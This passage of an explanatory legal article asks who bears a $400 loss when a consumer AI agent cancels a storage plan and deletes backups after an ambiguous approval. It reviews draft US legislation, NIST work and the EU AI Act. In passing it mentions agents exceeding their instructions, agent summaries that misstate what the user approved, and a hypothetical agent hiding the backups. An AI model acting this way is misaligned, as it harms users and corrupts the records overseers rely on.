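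Wagman suggests deciding in advance who should pay, for instance by asking which party can prevent the harm most cheaply. When the card industry introduced chip cards, it similarly put certain counterfeit losses on whichever party hadn't adopted the chip. Each user in this example could have prevented the loss by checking what the plan did before answering. But the supplier could have prevented it most cheaply, because a single change to the question would have protected 250 of them. A New York enforcement attorney quoted by PYMNTS goes further, saying AI providers should bear the losses whenever their software exceeds its instructions.

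A recorded yes should probably shift the loss to the user only if the question named the action and any serious consequence that the agent knew or could easily have found, the supplier can produce the whole exchange, and the user had a real option to refuse. Under these conditions, a user who said yes to "Cancel your cloud storage plan and delete its daily laptop backups?" would have a hard time recovering the $400, while one who said yes to the question about 90 days would not be bound in the same way. These conditions are also easy to check, which matters when the sum in dispute is less than a lawyer charges for an hour.

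### Laws and standards on proof of delegation

In the United States, the main bill on consumer agents is the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), S. 5051. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

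The bill would give people the right to use registered agents on large online platforms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would require agents to follow users' instructions and expectations, avoid self-dealing and keep real-time records that others can audit. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify or write standards for proving that a user delegated authority to an agent. The bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent with valid credentials does something the user didn't authorize.

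The June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate bill would require an agent to keep records of "actions taken on the user's behalf" and give them to the user on request, except for records the user had told it to delete. A record of an action need not include the question the agent asked beforehand, so a supplier could comply without keeping the clarification dialogue. The draft also says that no contract or "form of user consent" can waive the agent's duties, including the duty to avoid reasonably foreseeable harm to the user. A user's yes could help show what the user directed, but it couldn't excuse an agent that knew about the backups and hid them. Luitel adds that the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence connecting the user's request to the records of the retailer and the payment service.

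NIST's draft concept paper of February 2026 covers how agents could show that they have permission to act, who gave it to them, and what they did with it. It imposes no duties, and NIST was still reviewing comments in August, when Luitel wrote about it. The proposed work would start with agents inside organizations and leave agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a personal assistant that logs in to a storage company's website, for later.

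The EU's AI Act is already law, but its logging duties don't yet apply. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Zhao gives the start date as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies that supply or use these systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The act doesn't require proof that a user delegated a particular task, and an assistant that cancels subscriptions probably isn't high-risk. Article 14 does require that human overseers of high-risk systems can stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output, and a log full of approvals is no evidence that they can.

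### The storage plan with the full dialogue

Suppose the user now sues the supplier for the $400. Suppliers often limit their liability in their terms, so assume that the terms don't decide this case and that the court applies agency law to the supplier. The evidence is the original exchange, with its timestamps and the text shown on the screen.

The user said yes to the agent's question, but the user's own request still helps show what that yes meant. The case then depends on whether the agent could reasonably believe that the user wanted to cancel this plan.

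The dialogue doesn't show what the agent had read about the plan. The supplier is in the best position to produce that evidence, so the court should decide for the user unless the supplier shows that the agent saw no sign of the backups, in which case the user bears the loss.

### The storage plan with only the agent's summary

This time the transcript is gone, and the supplier has the agent's note: "User approved cancelling subscriptions unopened for 90 days." The note favors the supplier more than the full dialogue did because it omits the word "use."

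The court should nevertheless decide for the user. Someone who relies on an agent's authority generally has to prove that authority, and a note written by the supplier's own software is poor proof. The note may have turned a question into an approval or left out a restriction, as the summaries and memories in the experiments did. If the user testifies that they asked only about things they don't use, the supplier has no better evidence to rebut that. The supplier would also have to explain what happened to the transcript before using the note to prove what the transcript contained.

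The result could change if the user had deleted the conversation. It would then be hard to blame the supplier for the missing record, and the court would have to choose between a note made at the time and the memory of a user who is claiming $400. A careful court might still find the user's account slightly more convincing.

### The storage plan with only a signed mandate

Here the court has a mandate signed by the user's phone. It permits cancelling, on that day only, plans the user last opened more than 90 days ago. The signature is valid and the storage company's receipt matches, but no one has a record of the conversation.

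On this evidence the supplier should probably win. The user approved the limits, and the agent appears to have stayed within them. The mandate doesn't mention use or backups, so the user would have only their own testimony to contradict a document they signed.

The user's best argument is that the storage plan's last-opened date was blank, so the plan didn't meet the limit. Because the supplier's software drafted the limit, a court that found both readings reasonable could choose the one that favors the user. But most people would say that a plan nobody has ever opened has also gone unopened for 90 days, so this argument may well not succeed.

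If the supplier signed the mandate in the user's place, the user should win, because the dispute is about whether the user approved those limits.
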